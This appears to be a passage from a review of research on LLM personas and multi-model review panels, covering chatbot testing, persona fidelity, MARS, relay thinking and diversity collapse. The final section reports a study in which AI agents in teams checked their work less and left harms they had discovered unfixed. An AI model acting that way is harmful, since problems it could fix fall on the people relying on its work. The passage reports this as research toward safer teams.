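The detailed personas had a personality profile, a simulated emotional state and a memory of their own diary. Agents with these personas produced 47% more notes than agents with simple personas, which produced barely more than agents with no persona. But one agent repeated eight times produced almost as many notes as eight different agents. If the repeated agent also had a detailed persona, as seems likely, most of the gain came from the detail rather than the variety. The counts include duplicates, so the eight different agents may have found more distinct issues.

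Expertise made a clearer difference. The eight judges with expert personas raised issues in 114 categories, compared with 60 for the seven with novice personas. The experts gave the chatbot technical details that a generic answer could not address. The judges recorded these issues in their diaries, and nobody checked how many were real failures.

### Do personas resemble the people they describe?

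A persona can be useful for testing even if it doesn't resemble any real person. But an organisation that uses one in place of a person from a particular group needs evidence that the model's judgments or behaviour match those of people in that group.

These studies contain little such evidence, and some of it is discouraging. One of the professional testers who worked with Deng and colleagues' system said most of its prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, not like members of it. This is one person's impression, but it concerns the knowledge an organisation would want from an insider. Deng and colleagues also cite several studies in which personas led models to produce stereotyped or biased text.

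Jung and Na compared their judges with 43 human raters, who talked to the same chatbot and scored it from 0 to 1. On average, a human's score differed from a persona's by 0.188 and from another human's by 0.201. This makes the personas' scores look human, but the test is easy to pass. If human scores follow a bell curve, a judge who always gave the average human score for the task would differ from a human by only

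0.201 / √2 ≈ 0.142

and would do better than the personas without imitating anybody. The comparison also did not match personas with people of the same background, so it cannot show whether a persona of a 62-year-old retired nurse scores a chatbot as such nurses do.

The personas behaved partly in line with their assigned personalities. Those with high neuroticism became more frustrated, and agreeable ones came to trust more easily. Both correlations were about 0.75, but the software was designed to adjust each persona's frustration and trust according to its personality, so it produced at least part of these correlations. The expected link between extraversion and engagement did not appear. The panel had no personas with disabilities and none over 70, so it would have been little help in finding problems that mainly affect those groups.

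Demographic traits explained little of the variation in the offensive-language ratings that Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined, so a faithful demographic persona might not differ much from any other. If a model's judgements change dramatically when its persona's race or age changes, the model is probably exaggerating the difference between the groups.

Researchers could test personas on conversations that human in-group raters have already judged, such as those in STAR. A model would judge each conversation once with no persona and once as a member of the targeted group. If the persona is accurate, its judgements should be closer to the group members' judgements than those made without a persona, and should vary about as much as the members' do.

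### Personas or different models?

The personas on a panel usually run on the same model, so they are likely to share its blind spots. An organisation can instead build a panel from models that different companies trained on different data. This is closer to recruiting varied reviewers than to assigning roles. Three studies include both approaches, but they measure correct answers or variety of ideas rather than flaws found.

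In *MARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one model answer a question and others review the answer. Another model, the meta-reviewer, then decided whether the first model had to revise its answer. One version gave the reviewers personas, such as conservative or aggressive. Across five models and three sets of questions, personas lowered accuracy in 11 of 15 comparisons, raised it in three and made no difference in one. If personas had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 3% chance of accuracy falling in at least 11 of the 14 comparisons where it changed.

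The researchers think that the models' randomness already provided enough variety and that aggressive reviewers criticised correct answers and caused needless revisions. A human devil's advocate who objects to everything creates a similar problem.

Mixing models did not reliably help in MARS either. On difficult science questions, a panel of only Mixtral 8x22b scored 44.0%. Four panels with Mixtral as the author and GPT-3.5 in some other roles scored between 41.7% and 46.4%. Panels with GPT-3.5 as the author beat the all-GPT-3.5 panel's 36.3% only when Mixtral was the meta-reviewer. Mixtral was the stronger model, so this improvement may reflect ability more than variety. Much better models have since replaced both.

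*Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports results more favourable to mixed models. Three small models worked as a relay to answer questions about images. Whenever the model writing the answer became unsure, all three proposed a continuation, and the most confident one took over. The relay answered 72.4% of 500 questions correctly. A single model playing a proponent, an opponent and a mediator scored 64.8%, 68.0% or 70.2%, depending on the model.

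This comparison changes both the method and the models, because the personas debated instead of working in a relay. The study also tested a relay with only one model, which offered three randomly varied continuations each time. It scored between 63.6% and 68.8%, so using different models seems to help when the method stays much the same. The evidence that different models beat personas is weaker, because the best persona version was only 2.2 percentage points behind and, with 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points.

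*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined the variety of ideas rather than accuracy. Groups of AI agents discussed a topic and wrote a research proposal. The researchers repeated this many times and estimated how many effectively distinct ideas the proposals contained. When all the agents used the same model, groups assigned the role of first-year PhD students scored 8.08, while groups assigned the roles of experts from different fields scored 4.65, the lowest of the five arrangements. However, an AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality.

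Chen and colleagues blame the lack of varied ideas on the combination of expertise and hierarchy, not on expert personas alone. In groups with a designated leader, other members opened a turn by agreeing in about 61% of the discussions and by objecting in fewer than 1%. When agents talked as equals, those playing senior researchers produced slightly more varied ideas than those playing junior ones. A review panel whose personas have different specialties may still produce only one opinion if they all defer to the first speaker or the chair.

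The researchers then gave each of the three members a different model: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Variety in the expert groups rose from 2.20 to 2.94 on a version of the score calculated within each topic. For the student groups, a comparison on five topics showed a small fall from 2.76 to 2.64, which could easily be chance. Another comparison, on 20 topics, showed a rise to 3.40, with more variety in 19 of them.

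The larger comparison is more trustworthy because it used the same topics and number of proposals for the mixed groups as for the single-model groups. The smaller comparison used 25 proposals per topic instead of 50, which tends to lower the score. The expert groups' gain also comes from the smaller comparison, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain.

A panel with more varied ideas does not necessarily find more flaws. An experiment could test this by planting flaws and comparing one model with three, each with and without personas, using the same procedure and amount of computation. It should count every flaw that any member reports, including those that a chair or a vote later removes.

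### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

A role can also help by making one agent responsible for acting, even if it doesn't change what the agent notices. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that teams of AI agents often acted less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. They attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams checked their work less often and were less likely to fix a harm after discovering it.

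Naming one agent as safety lead raised the team's safety score by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety document as well raised it by 32. Mutual critique, in which agents comment on one another's work, did not reliably help. An agent can criticise another agent's work and still leave the problem for someone else to fix.

An agent working alone scored 24 points higher than an ordinary team, so the safety lead brought the team to about the level of one agent with no special role. Differences in whether agents tested for problems, discovered them and fixed them accounted for 84% of the 24-point gap.
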